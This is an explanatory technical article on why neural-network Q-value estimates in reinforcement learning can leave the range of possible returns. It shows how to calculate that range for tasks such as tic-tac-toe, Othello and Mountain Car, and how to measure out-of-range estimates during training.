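# When a neural network's Q-values leave the range of possible returns

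## Q-values and how a neural network learns them

A program learning to play tic-tac-toe receives +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, and nothing before the game ends. Yet the neural network in Probably wrong's *Computers learning Tic-Tac-Toe Pt. 2* (2025), a personal blog post, predicts outcomes from about −7 to 4 for single moves.

Those predictions are estimates of Q-values, a concept from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from numerical rewards rather than worked examples. A Q-value is the total reward to expect after taking a particular action in a particular situation. No game of tic-tac-toe can end worse than −1, so an estimate of −7 is wrong however the program plays. The blogger's figures include illegal moves and boards that no game can reach, so some of the worst estimates may do no harm. Even so, the blogger would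 expect a well-tuned network to come much closer to the true values.

### The basic quantities

An agent is a program that acts on an environment. At each step the agent observes a state, such as a board position or a screen image, and picks an action. The environment then returns a reward, which is a single number, and moves to the next state. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in any state. "Take the centre if it is free, otherwise any empty square" is a policy, and so is perfect play. In a two-player game the opponent usually counts as part of the environment, so the next state is the board after the opponent's reply.

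What the agent tries to make large is the return, the sum of all rewards from the present step onward, with later rewards weighted down:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.8, a win worth 1 on the agent's third move from now is delayed by two steps, so it contributes 0.8 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.64 to the return. Probably wrong's *Computers learning Tic-Tac-Toe Pt. 1* (2025), which covers the same game without a neural network, explains that only the immediate reward counts when γ = 0, so every move except the last looks equally worthless. It also explains that when γ = 1, a win is worth the same however far off it is.

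Reward and return are easy to mix up, and Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, puts "confusing reward with value" first in a list of practical pitfalls. A return covers all the rewards from a given step to the end, whereas a reward belongs to a single step, so in a task that gives rewards at many steps, the return can lie far outside the range of any single reward. The return range, the interval between the lowest and highest return that a task allows, must therefore be calculated separately.

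The Q-value of an action *a* in a state *s* is the return to expect if the agent takes *a* now and follows a stated policy π from then on:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,G_t \;\big|\; \text{take } a \text{ in } s, \text{ then follow } \pi\,\big]$$

The symbol 𝔼 means an average over all chance events, including an opponent's unpredictable replies. The optimal Q-value, written Q*, is the highest Q-value that any policy can reach from a given state and action. An agent that knows the optimal Q-values needs no further planning, because it can choose the action with the largest Q* in its current state.

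A true Q-value depends on the environment as well as on the policy. For example, the blogger's tabular agent learned against an opponent that moved at random, and came to win about 90% of its games as second player. A minimax player, which assumes a perfect opponent, won only about 80% as second player and drew the rest. Minimax values include more zeros and negative numbers for the same boards, but each set of values is correct for its own opponent. We therefore usually need to know which true value an estimate stands for before we can call it wrong. An estimate of −7, however, is wrong for any opponent because it is outside the range of possible returns.

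### The Bellman equation and one update by hand

The return has a structure that makes learning possible. It equals the present reward plus γ times the return from the next step, or G<sub>t</sub> = r<sub>t</sub> + γG<sub>t+1</sub>. If the agent acts as well as possible from the next state *s′* onward, the expected value of that remaining return is the largest optimal Q-value available there. This gives the Bellman optimality equation:

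$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \;\middle|\; s,a \right]$$

Here *a′* ranges over the actions the agent can take in *s′*. The optimal Q-values satisfy this equation for every state and action.

Q-learning turns the equation into a procedure. The agent keeps a table with one entry for each pair of state and action, starts it at arbitrary numbers, and after every step adjusts the entry for the action it has just taken:

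$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \right]$$

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves. The quantity in square brackets is the target. Its first part is the reward from the environment, and its second part comes from the agent's own table. Building a target from the agent's own estimate of the next state is called bootstrapping.

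Suppose every entry starts at 0.6 and γ is 0.8, as in the blogger's tabular experiment, and α is 0.5 to simplify the arithmetic (the blogger used 0.01). The agent marks the square that completes its line. This ends the game, so there are no future rewards to estimate and the target is the reward, 1. The entry for that move becomes 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.8.

In a later game the agent reaches the position one move earlier, plays the same way, and the opponent gives the same reply. The reward for this step is 0. The best entry in the next state is now the 0.8 just computed, so the target is 0 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the earlier entry moves from 0.6 to 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.62. The win has begun to raise the value of the move before the winning one. If the opponent always replied this way, further repetitions would bring the later entry towards 1 and the earlier entry towards 0.8, their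 true values.

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that such a table converges to the optimal Q-values with probability 1. Their theorem requires bounded rewards and infinitely many trials of every action in every state. For each state-action pair, the learning rates must also shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite, but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite. The theorem covers only values stored in a table. Watkins and Dayan warn that Q-learning may not converge correctly with other representations, which include neural networks.

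### What changes when a network replaces the table

Tic-tac-toe has 5,478 reachable positions by the blogger's count, and a table can hold them all. A video game has far too many possible screens for a table, and the agent will see most of them at most once. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues replaced the table with a deep Q-network, or DQN, and trained it on seven Atari 2600 games. Two years later, the same group at DeepMind extended the method to 49 games in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, which describes the version that most later work starts from.

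A DQN takes the state as input and has one output unit for each action. A single pass through the network therefore gives the Q-estimates for all actions, and finding the largest only requires comparing a few numbers (between 4 and 18 in the Atari games). The last layer is linear, which means that each output is a weighted sum of the units in the layer before, plus a constant. No function then limits the result to an interval, so an output can be any real number. The network also produces estimates for illegal moves. In tic-tac-toe, it has an output unit for every square of the board, and the program that uses the network has to ignore the estimates for occupied squares.

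Training no longer overwrites an entry. It changes the network's weights, written θ, so as to reduce the squared difference between estimate and target:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\big(y - Q(s,a;\theta)\big)^2\right], \qquad y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-)$$

The symbol θ⁻ marks an earlier set of weights. Each step of gradient descent treats the target *y* as a constant and shifts θ slightly in the direction that brings Q(s, a; θ) closer to *y*. This resembles ordinary supervised learning, in which a network learns to reproduce known answers, except that, as Mnih and colleagues point out, the answers here depend on the network's weights instead of being fixed before training starts.

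When an action ends the game, the target is the reward alone, *y* = *r*, with no next-state value added. In tic-tac-toe, only these final transitions contain a +1 or a −1. Every other target is γ times a number that the network produced. The second player makes at most four moves, so in a full-length game only one of that player's four transitions has a target that contains the actual result, and the other three targets are estimates. A program that doesn't treat final transitions separately adds to the result a discounted output for the finished board. No target ever corrects that output directly, because nobody moves from a finished board. The programmer can also decide what counts as an ending. In Atari games with a life counter, the 2015 version of DQN treated the loss of a life as the end of an episode during training, which removes everything after that point from the target.

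Each Q-value in a table can be changed without affecting the others, but a network computes all its Q-values from the same weights. The loss involves only the action the agent took, yet a step that reduces it also changes the estimates for other actions in that state and for other states. This is usually useful, because it lets the agent evaluate a screen it has never seen based on similar screens it has seen. But an update at one state can also wrongly change the values of others, including the state that supplied the target, as van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018) describe in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*.

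DQN has two components that address the difficulties of training in this way. The first is experience replay, in which the agent stores each transition (state, action, reward, next state) in a memory and trains on random samples from it instead of on the latest step. The Atari agents kept the most recent million frames and drew 32 transitions at a time, while the tic-tac-toe network drew 128 from a store of up to 10,000. Random sampling breaks up runs of similar consecutive steps and lets the agent use each transition in many updates. It also weakens a feedback loop in which the agent's current preference determines what data it sees next. For example, an agent without replay that favours moving left trains almost entirely on what happens at the left of the screen.

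The other component, which the 2015 version added, is the target network. Every *C* updates, the program copies the weights θ into a second network, θ⁻, and computes all targets from that copy for the next *C* updates. Mnih and colleagues explain that an update that raises the estimate for one state often also raises the estimates for the state that follows, and therefore the target, which can cause oscillation or divergence. Computing targets from an older copy delays this effect. The tic-tac-toe network had no such copy. The blogger left it out to find out whether it matters in so small a game, and recommends a separate network for most larger tasks.

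The 2015 agent also used two kinds of clipping during training. It clipped every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1, so that one learning rate would suit games with very different scores. It also clipped the error *y* − Q(s, a; θ) to the interval from −1 to 1 in each update, which limits how much a single transition can change the weights. Neither kind of clipping limits the Q-estimates themselves, which can still move any distance over many small updates.

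A network with a linear output layer can still learn sensible values, even though it could output a number like −7 at any moment. Mnih and colleagues followed a trained network through one rally of Pong, which gives a reward of +1 or −1 for each point. As the ball approached the agent's paddle, all actions had values around 0.7. A moment later, the value of "down", which would have missed the ball, fell to −0.9, while the value of "up" stayed high. After the agent hit the ball, the values rose until the ball reached the far edge, where they reflected the coming reward of 1.

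### Actor, critic and the source of the data

A DQN picks its action by comparing outputs, which works only when the actions form a short list. A robot arm that can apply any torque within some interval has no such list. The course slides *Deep Reinforcement Learning* set out the alternative: the network takes a state and an action together and returns the value of that one pair, and the action can then be a continuous quantity. Finding the best action now requires a search, and actor-critic methods give that work to a second network. The actor is the policy: it receives a state and outputs an action, or a probability distribution over actions. The critic estimates values. In the designs that matter most here it is a Q-network for single pairs, and its target replaces the maximum over next actions with the action that the actor would choose:

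$$y = r + \gamma\, Q\big(s', \pi(s')\big)$$

The actor learns to output actions to which the critic assigns high values. Some critics estimate the value of a state alone, not of an action in that state. Critics commonly bootstrap, as a DQN does, so they can also produce impossible values.

Learning is on-policy when it estimates the value of the policy that generates the experience, and off-policy when it estimates the value of one policy from experience that another produced. Q-learning is off-policy because the maximum in its target is the value of the best-rated action at the next step, even if the agent took a different one. The Atari agents, for instance, chose at random with probability ε and took the best-rated action otherwise; ε fell from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames and then stayed there. Replay makes the data differ more from the policy being evaluated, because the memory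 holds the actions of many earlier versions of the agent.

Offline learning is the extreme case, because the agent must learn from a fixed set of recorded transitions, perhaps from human operators or an older controller, without taking any actions. Many states will have unseen actions, meaning actions that were tried there rarely or never. The network still outputs a Q-estimate for each of them, and the maximum in the target may select it. An agent that can act will eventually try an action it overrates and receive a reward that contradicts the estimate, but an offline agent never gets to try it.

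## Working out the range in which true values can lie

Stack Overflow question 48076247 concerns a neural network that learns the board game Othello. A win is worth +1 and a loss −1, yet the network predicts Q-values above 3. A Q-value estimates a return, which can add up many rewards, so these predictions are not necessarily a fault. To tell, we also need to know how often the program gives a reward, what discount factor it uses, and whether it gives any reward besides the result of the game.

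### The bound for a task without a time limit

Suppose that no single reward is below r<sub>min</sub> or above r<sub>max</sub>. No return can then exceed what an agent would collect by receiving r<sub>max</sub> at every step forever:

$$G_t \;\le\; r_{\max}\,(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots) \;=\; \frac{r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

To see where the fraction comes from, call the sum in brackets S. Multiplying S by γ gives the same sum without its first term, so γS = S − 1, and therefore S = 1/(1 − γ) whenever γ is below 1. The same argument with r<sub>min</sub> gives the lower end:

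$$\frac{r_{\min}}{1-\gamma} \;\le\; Q^{\pi}(s,a) \;\le\; \frac{r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

A Q-value is an average of possible returns, so it cannot lie outside their range. This bound holds for every policy, including the best one, so we can apply it without knowing which policy an estimate refers to.

DQN clips Atari rewards to the interval from −1 to 1. With γ = 0.99, 1/(1 − γ) is 100, so true values lie between −100 and 100. Van Hasselt and colleagues used this limit in their Atari experiments and gave the name soft divergence to estimates that fall outside this range but stay finite. They add that attainable values are usually much smaller, since a return of 100 would take a point at every step forever. In a game that pays at most one point every ten steps, the highest possible value is 1/(1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup>), or about 10.5. An estimate of 60 is therefore impossible in that game, even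 though it lies between −100 and 100.

When the extreme rewards aren't known in advance, the range can be estimated from observed rewards. To clip their critic's targets for simulated robots, Kubo, Parmas and Ishii (2025), in *Double Horizon Model-Based Policy Optimization*, took the 1st and 99th percentiles of the rewards in recent simulated runs and divided each by 1 − γ. They didn't use the minimum and maximum because a few outliers would have made the range extremely broad. About one reward in fifty lies outside these percentiles, so an estimate slightly beyond the resulting range is suspicious but not proven wrong.

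### Time limits and early endings

If exactly T rewards remain, the sum stops after T terms, and the factor 1/(1 − γ) becomes

$$1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{T-1} \;=\; \frac{1-\gamma^{T}}{1-\gamma}$$

When γ = 1 the factor is simply T. Multiplying r<sub>min</sub> and r<sub>max</sub> by the entries below gives the two ends of the range.

| Discount factor | T = 10 | T = 50 | T = 200 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
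| 0.9 | 6.5 | 9.9 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.6 | 39.5 | 86.6 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 10.0 | 48.8 | 181.4 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 10 | 50 | 200 | no bound |

A time limit of T steps hardly changes the range when T is several times larger than 1/(1 − γ), because discounting reduces the rewards after step T to almost nothing.

Many episodes can also end before the limit. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual way to treat an ending, in which the agent enters a state that leads only to itself and gives zero reward from then on. Zero thus becomes a possible reward even in a task that never gives it before the episode ends. This doesn't change the range if r<sub>min</sub> is negative and r<sub>max</sub> is positive. But if every reward is negative, the best outcome is for the episode to end after one step, so the upper end of the range is r<sub>max</sub>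 itself, not a multiple of it. If every reward is positive, ending after one step is the worst outcome, so the lower end is r<sub>min</sub>.

Mountain Car, a standard practice task, shows why the correction matters. According to the Farama Foundation's documentation page, *Mountain Car*, a car starts at the bottom of a valley, receives a reward of −1 at every step, and finishes when it reaches a flag on the right-hand hill. The program cuts an attempt off after 200 steps.

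With γ = 0.99, an action that reaches the flag immediately has a return of −1, and an attempt that uses all 200 steps has a return of −(1 − 0.99<sup>200</sup>)/0.01, or about −86.6. The range is therefore −86.6 to −1, provided the cut-off counts as a real ending. The uncorrected bound would put both ends at −100, which would mean that every state had the same value.

The range also narrows as time runs out. With 50 steps left, the lowest possible return in Mountain Car is −39.5. The network's only inputs are the car's position and velocity, so its estimate for a given position and velocity is the same whether 200 steps remain or 50. Pardo and colleagues studied this problem in a small grid world where an attempt lasts at most three steps, each move gives a reward of −1 and the better of two goals gives 50. An agent whose input did not include the remaining time learned positive values for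 squares too far from either goal to reach it in time. By their formula, a square four moves from the better goal, with the other goal no closer, gets a value of about 12. The highest possible return from that square in three steps is 0, from staying put, so 12 is outside the square's range even though it is well inside the range for the whole task.

### Games that pay only at the end

The general bound is far too loose for most board games. With rewards of ±1 and γ = 0.99, it runs from −100 to 100, so it does not rule out the Othello predictions above 3. If the program gives a reward only once, for the result at the end of the game, the return has at most one non-zero term and lies between −1 and 1 for any discount factor.

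Van Eck and van Wezel (2005), in *Reinforcement Learning and its Application to Othello*, used these rewards: +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and 0 for every earlier move. They set γ to 1 because they cared about winning, not about winning quickly. A true Q-value here equals the probability of winning minus the probability of losing. Two probabilities can differ by at most 1, so a prediction of 3 doesn't correspond to any possible chances of winning and losing.

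Young, Vasan and Hayward (2016), in *NeuroHex*, read their network's outputs in the same way for Hex, a board game without draws or chance. Under perfect play each position is either won or lost, so every optimal Q-value is exactly 1 or −1. An estimate of 0.2 can never equal the optimal value, but it is a reasonable expression of uncertainty, equivalent to a 60% chance of winning. An estimate of 1.2 would mean a 110% chance. (Both game programs used output functions that cannot leave the interval from −1 to 1, so neither could have produced such a number.)

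With γ below 1, the range for an early position is narrower still. An Othello game lasts at most 60 moves, or about 30 for each player. If γ is 0.99 and the result arrives on the agent's thirtieth move, discounting applies 29 times from its first move, so a win is worth 0.99<sup>29</sup>, or about 0.75, and a loss about −0.75. These limits are approximate because a game ends early if neither player can move. They also depend on what the program counts as a step. In NeuroHex, which plays against itself, each player's move is a separate step. An Othello program built that way would discount a result on the sixtieth move 59 times, so a win would be worth about 0.55.

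Programmers often add a small cost per move so that the agent doesn't waste time. Suppose every move that does not end the game costs 0.01, and γ is still 0.99. It seems that a long lost game must now be worth less than −1, but the lowest possible value stays at exactly −1. If the agent loses on its n-th move from now, the return is

$$-0.01\cdot\frac{1-0.99^{\,n-1}}{1-0.99} \;-\; 0.99^{\,n-1} \;=\; -(1-0.99^{\,n-1}) - 0.99^{\,n-1} \;=\; -1$$

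The step penalties add up exactly as fast as discounting shrinks the loss, because −0.01/(1 − 0.99) = −1. A game that never ended would also be worth −1. A Bellman step gives the same lower bound, because if the next position is worth at least −1, the present one is worth at least −0.01 + 0.99 × (−1) = −1.

This result depends on the rewards and the discount factor. If the final move also costs 0.01, the lowest value is −1.01. With a cost of 0.02 per move, a loss on the thirtieth move is worth about −1.25. With a cost of 0.01 but no discounting, it is worth −1.29. The same one-step check works for any such game. A candidate minimum passes if neither a final reward nor an ordinary reward plus γ times the candidate falls below it.

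A program may also give the game's result as a reward at every move instead of only the last. Meng, Yazidi and colleagues (2021) did this in *Expert Q-learning*, training Othello networks with γ = 0.99. The reward at each state was the final result, discounted by the state's distance from the end of the game, and the Q-learning target then added the discounted value of the next state. If n of the agent's moves remain and the discounting counts only those moves, the return from a won game is n × 0.99<sup>n−1</sup>, which is about 22 for n = 30. They report that their baseline network's values for the opening position rose drastically after about 40,000 training iterations, and they attribute the rise to overestimation. The network's score against a partly random opponent fell from 0.68 to 0.49 between iterations 50,000 and 100,000, which supports their explanation. An opening value above 1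 would not support it, because these rewards allow true returns above 1.

The stored transitions are therefore the first thing to check in the Stack Overflow case. If every reward is 0 except on the last transition of each game, where it can be +1, 0 or −1, a prediction above 3 is outside the range of possible returns.

### What else moves the range

The range depends on the rewards that enter the training target, after any processing. Multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies the range by 10. Adding a constant to every reward shifts each return by that constant times the factor in the table, so returns from long episodes shift more than those from short ones. Normalisation, which rescales rewards by their observed mean and spread, can move the range during training as those statistics change. For example, if an Othello agent wins and loses equally often and receives one reward of ±1 in every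 30 moves, the standard deviation of its rewards is about 0.18. Dividing by it turns a win into about 5.5, so a prediction of 3 is then within the range. A program may also use two scales. Kubo and colleagues normalise rewards to train a model that predicts them, then convert the predictions back to the original scale for policy learning.

Shaping rewards are extra rewards that guide an agent towards useful intermediate positions. One common form gives each state *s* a potential Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from *s* to *s′*. Over a whole game the intermediate potentials cancel. If finished positions have potential 0, every return from *s* changes by −Φ(s), so the actions in *s* keep their order even though their values change. For example, if γ = 1 and an Othello position has potential −2, perhaps because the opponent holds a corner, its value is 3 instead of 1 when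 the agent goes on to win. Other kinds of shaping rewards do not cancel, so the range has to include their full sum.

Soft actor-critic, a widely used actor-critic method, adds a bonus for keeping the policy random. Its critic estimates a soft Q-value, which Kubo and colleagues define in a form equivalent to

$$Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,r_0 + \sum_{t\ge 1}\gamma^t\big(r_t - \alpha\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\big)\Big]$$

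Here α sets the size of the bonus, and π(a | s) is the probability of the chosen action. When the number of actions is finite, no probability exceeds 1, so −log π is never negative and the bonus can only raise values. With four actions, α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, it raises the upper end of the range by at most 13.7.

With continuous actions, π is a probability density, which can exceed 1, and the bonus can then be negative. A policy that is uniform over an interval of width 0.1 has a density of 10. At α = 0.1, its bonus is −0.1 × log 10, or about −0.23 per step, which adds up to −22.8 over an endless task with γ = 0.99. For a simulated humanoid with 17 independent action dimensions, each with that density, the total would be about −388. A critic can therefore correctly output large negative values in a task with no negative rewards. Densities have no upper limit, so the lower end of the range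 has to be calculated from the values of α and log π in the training logs. A range based on rewards alone, like the percentile range above, omits the bonus.

Finally, a program may continue to bootstrap when an attempt reaches its time limit, so that only a real ending removes the next state's value from the target. Pardo and colleagues recommend this when the limit exists only for the convenience of training and the agent should learn to act indefinitely. *Learning to Locomote* (2020), a study of simulated walking, calls this technique infinite bootstrapping and reports significant improvements, particularly on two tasks where attempts often reach the limit.

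Under this rule, correct values can exceed every return in the training data. One of Pardo and colleagues' tasks gives a reward of 1 each time the agent pushes a cube onto a target, and the target then moves. Training attempts lasted 50 steps, which was usually enough time to reach one target. With γ = 0.99, the true value at the start would be about 2.0 for an agent that reached a target every 40 steps indefinitely, but the first 50 steps would contribute only 0.68 of that.

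The range therefore depends on how the code handles the step limit, which the task's description may not specify. According to Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, Gymnasium now reports real endings and cut-offs separately because a lot of tutorial code got the distinction wrong. In Mountain Car, an estimate of −95 is impossible if the code treats the 200-step limit as a real ending. If the code bootstraps past the limit, the lowest possible value is −100, and −95 may be correct for a policy that rarely reaches the flag.

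## Measuring how far predictions leave the range

In *How to bound DQN critic estimate or RL training progress y-axis*, forum user CAC (2019) described a DQN agent whose episodes scored about −1,000 while the network's first few estimates were orders of magnitude larger. The estimates stretched the training plot's vertical axis so far that nobody could see whether the scores were improving. CAC asked how to bound either the estimates or the axis. The accepted answer was to find out why the estimates were so large, since rescaling the plot would not remove their effect on training.

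A plot like this also compares an episode score, which is usually the plain sum of the rewards, with the network's estimate of a discounted return. Suppose an agent receives −5 at each of 200 steps and γ is 0.99. The score is −1,000, but the return from the first step is −5 × 86.6 = −433, so an accurate estimate would look wrong by more than half. An error of several orders of magnitude is obvious despite this mismatch, but smaller errors become visible only when both numbers use the same discounting.

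### What to record during training

We set aside a fixed sample of stored transitions, perhaps a few thousand. At regular intervals during training, we pass the sampled states through the network and record the minimum, the maximum and a few percentiles of its Q-values, such as the 1st, 50th and 99th. The sample should stay the same size, because a larger sample tends to have a lower minimum and a higher maximum even if the network hasn't changed.

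We need these figures both for the actions stored in the data and for all the actions available in the same states. If the estimates for the stored actions are in range but some of the others are not, the impossible values belong to actions that the network has rarely or never trained on, but they can still enter the targets. With continuous actions, we can evaluate the actor's choice and some random actions in each state instead of all of them.

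The Q-values of illegal moves need a separate record. They have no direct effect if the program excludes illegal moves both when it plays and when it computes targets. If it excludes them only when it plays, an illegal move's Q-value can still be the maximum used in a target. The minimum and maximum of the targets are therefore worth recording too, because a target outside the range trains the network towards an impossible value.

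Averages can hide such values. Suppose a batch from a board game with results of ±1 contains 127 estimates of 0.2 and one of −7. The batch mean is 0.14, and the mean of the absolute values, usually written mean |Q|, is 0.25. Both are within the range of possible returns. Mean |Q| also loses the sign. In Mountain Car, where true values lie between −86.6 and −1 if the time limit counts as an ending, a mean |Q| of 40 could come from plausible estimates near −40 or from impossible ones near +40.

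Next we measure the share of estimates below the return range and the share above it, again for each group of actions. If the limits depend on the state, for example because few steps remain, we should use that state's limits. A small excess is normal near the edge of the range. A position that is certainly won has a true value of 1, and a network with random errors of about 0.02 will give it slightly more than 1 about half the time. So we also measure how far the estimates go beyond the limit. A median excess of 0.02 and one of 6 require different responses even if the shares are equal.

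The training loss can't replace these counts, because it only measures how well the estimates match targets that the network helped to compute. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) points out that if every estimate is 100 too high and γ is 0.99, each estimate differs from its target by only 1.

### Comparing estimates with returns

An estimate of 0.7 for a position that the agent usually loses is inside the range but badly wrong. To find such errors, we need actual returns. We get one by putting the agent in state *s*, making it take action *a*, letting it follow a fixed policy until the episode ends, and adding up the discounted rewards. According to *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022), a return observed under a policy is an unbiased estimate of the true Q-value for that policy.

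However, a single return is very noisy. If a move has a true value of 0.2 in a game without draws, every game returns either 1 or −1. The average return has a standard error of about 0.22 over 20 games and about 0.05 over 400. We therefore need many games to show that an estimate of 0.4 is too high for this move, but we can reject an estimate of 1.4 without playing any because no return exceeds 1.

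Researchers have divided the simulation time in different ways:

- Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, compared the average estimate over 10,000 states with the average discounted return of 1,000 episodes. The episodes started from states in the replay memory and followed the current policy. This reveals a bias that most estimates share, but errors in opposite directions cancel.
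- Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning*, ran the current policy from random starting states and compared the estimate with the return for every state-action pair it visited. They could then calculate both the average error and how much the error varied between pairs.
- The procedure in *Balancing Value Underestimation and Overestimation with Realistic Actor-Critic* (2021) collects 100 state-action pairs by running the policy, draws 20 of them, and simulates 20 runs from each. It covers fewer pairs but measures each one more precisely.

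If we only follow the policy, we will miss many estimates that are far too low. A policy that prefers high estimates avoids an action with an estimate of −7, so that action hardly ever appears in the test episodes. To test that estimate, we have to force the agent to take the action once and then follow the policy again. This requires a simulator that can start from a chosen state, which is easy for a board game but often impossible for a physical robot.

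The returns must come from the policy that the estimates describe. For an actor-critic method, this is the current actor. If the critic's estimates include soft actor-critic's entropy bonus, the sampled returns must include the bonus for every step after the first. For Q-learning, the usual choice is the greedy policy, which always takes the action with the highest current estimate. Random exploration should be switched off because it lowers the returns.

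Some comparisons use the finished agent's returns instead, including those in the 2016 Double DQN experiments and *Approximating two value functions instead of one* (2019). This gives one stable reference line throughout training, but an early estimate below that line may be correct for the weaker policy the agent had at the time. Returns from the current greedy policy can mislead in the other direction, because Q-learning is meant to estimate the values of the best possible policy. An estimate may be higher than the return because the agent makes a mistake later in the game, even if the estimate for this move is correct.

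A test run that stops early omits part of the return. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, γ is 0.99 and the run stops after 200 steps, the missing part can be as large as 0.99<sup>200</sup> × 100, or about 13.4. So if the training code bootstraps past the time limit, the test runs should continue well beyond that limit, and we should leave out pairs the agent visits shortly before a run stops.

The following numbers are invented. They describe a board game in which the reward is 1, 0 or −1 at the end, with γ = 1. Each average return comes from 100 games in which the agent makes the listed move and then plays greedily.

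| Position and move | Times in data | Estimate | Average return | Estimate minus return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first move | 240 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.07 |
| A, second move | 3 | −2.40 | −0.10 | −2.30 |
| B, first move | 180 | 0.70 | −0.35 | 1.05 |
| B, second move | 95 | 0.28 | 0.30 | −0.02 |
| C, first move | 310 | 1.04 | 0.96 | 0.08 |
| C, second move | 0 | 2.19 | 0.08 | 2.11 |

Half of the estimates are outside the range from −1 to 1. Among the four moves that are common in the data, only one has an estimate outside the range, by 0.04. For the two rare moves, one estimate is far above the range and the other is far below it. The mean estimate is 0.41, which is inside the range, so it doesn't reveal these errors. Mean |Q| is 1.21, so at least one estimate must be outside the range, but this doesn't show whether it is too high or too low.

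The largest error, in position A, doesn't affect the agent's choice of move. The agent correctly prefers the first move, and would do so whether its estimate for the second were −2.40 or −0.10. In position C, the impossible estimate of 2.19 makes the agent choose a move worth 0.08 over one worth 0.96. In position B, both estimates are in range but the agent still picks the worse move, a mistake that can be detected only from the sampled returns.

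The average error in the table is only 0.17 because the large errors nearly cancel. The standard deviation of the errors, about 1.3, is a much better measure of the problem. Chen and colleagues consider this spread as important as the average, since adding the same error to every estimate doesn't change the order of the actions. In their tests on a simulated humanoid, soft actor-critic with 20 updates per step had an average bias slightly closer to zero than their own method did, but its errors varied more between state-action pairs and it learned poorly.

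Chen and colleagues also divide each error by the absolute value of the average return to compare errors from early and late in training. In an evenly balanced game, the average return is close to zero, so this ratio can become very large. Dividing by the width of the return range avoids this problem.

### Early growth as a warning

Sampling returns takes time, whereas a training program can record mean |Q| with almost no extra computation. In *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested whether growth in mean |Q| early in training predicts how soon a run will fail. They analysed 612 runs of soft actor-critic (SAC) and TD3, an actor-critic method that Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger introduced. At least 67 of these runs repeat or continue another run. The agents learned to move five simulated bodies: HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Hopper, Ant and Humanoid.

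The experiment was a stress test. The critics had two hidden layers of 2,048 units each, with no normalisation to control the size of the units' outputs. The update-to-data ratio, which is the number of gradient updates per step of new experience, ranged from 2 to 16. A guard stopped a run when the critic's loss exceeded 10<sup>8</sup>, when mean |Q| over a batch exceeded 10<sup>6</sup>, or when either was no longer finite. In 155 of the 157 runs that the guard stopped, the loss passed its limit first, usually when mean |Q| was in the hundreds of thousands.

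These limits are far above any return range in the earlier examples, so the guard would never trigger for a tic-tac-toe network that outputs −7. With γ = 0.99, which Bu and colleagues used, a true value of 100,000 would require a reward of 1,000 at every step forever.

The warning signal is the slope of log<sub>10</sub>|Q| between steps 5,000 and 15,000. The first 5,000 steps only collect data. For example, if mean |Q| rises from 25 at step 5,000 to 1,000 at step 15,000, its logarithm increases by 1.6, a slope of 0.16 per thousand steps. Bu and colleagues tested the signal mainly on Walker2d and Ant with four updates per step. Within 80,000 steps, the guard stopped 31 of 64 Walker2d runs and 11 of 32 Ant runs, although the runs for each task differed only in their random seed.

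The signal's concordance is the share of comparable pairs of runs in which the run with the steeper slope was stopped first. Guessing would score 0.5. Concordance was 0.78 on Walker2d and 0.98 on Ant. It was 0.75 on 60 Walker2d runs collected after the measurement period was set. The value of log<sub>10</sub>|Q| at step 15,000 ranked the runs about as well as the slope, so comparing runs at the same early step is enough.

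In the runs that the guard later stopped, the warning came well before the failure. Mean |Q| still grew by a median factor of 122 on Walker2d and 389 on Ant after step 15,000. The growth slowed over time, so extending the early slope as a straight line predicted the stop too early, by a median of 32,000 steps on Walker2d. The slope can rank runs, but predicting when a run will fail requires a separate fit to earlier runs.

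Counting dormant units, which output zero for every input in a test batch, did not help predict failure. In randomly chosen pairs of one stopped run and one surviving run, the stopped run had more dormant units at step 15,000 about 53% of the time on Walker2d and 43% on Ant, close to the 50% expected by chance. On HalfCheetah with 16 updates per step, more than three quarters of the units were dormant, yet mean |Q| stayed in the hundreds and the scores kept rising through step 60,000. A fall in the effective rank, which measures how many independent features the last hidden layer computes, predicted failure about as well as the slope did, but measuring it requires extra computation on a test batch.

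A run that the guard doesn't stop can still have Q-values far outside the range of possible returns. All 64 Walker2d runs reached a mean |Q| of at least 10,000, and the 33 that the guard did not stop ended with a median of about 104,000. The median best score across all 64 runs was only 449 per episode. The entropy bonus may explain part of the gap between the Q-values and the scores, since the program adjusted the bonus's size automatically, but the bonus would have to be enormous to explain all of it. A range check would probably have flagged every run, while the slope shows which runs will reach the guard's much higher limit first. Neither the slope nor mean |Q| shows whether the estimates were moving up or down.

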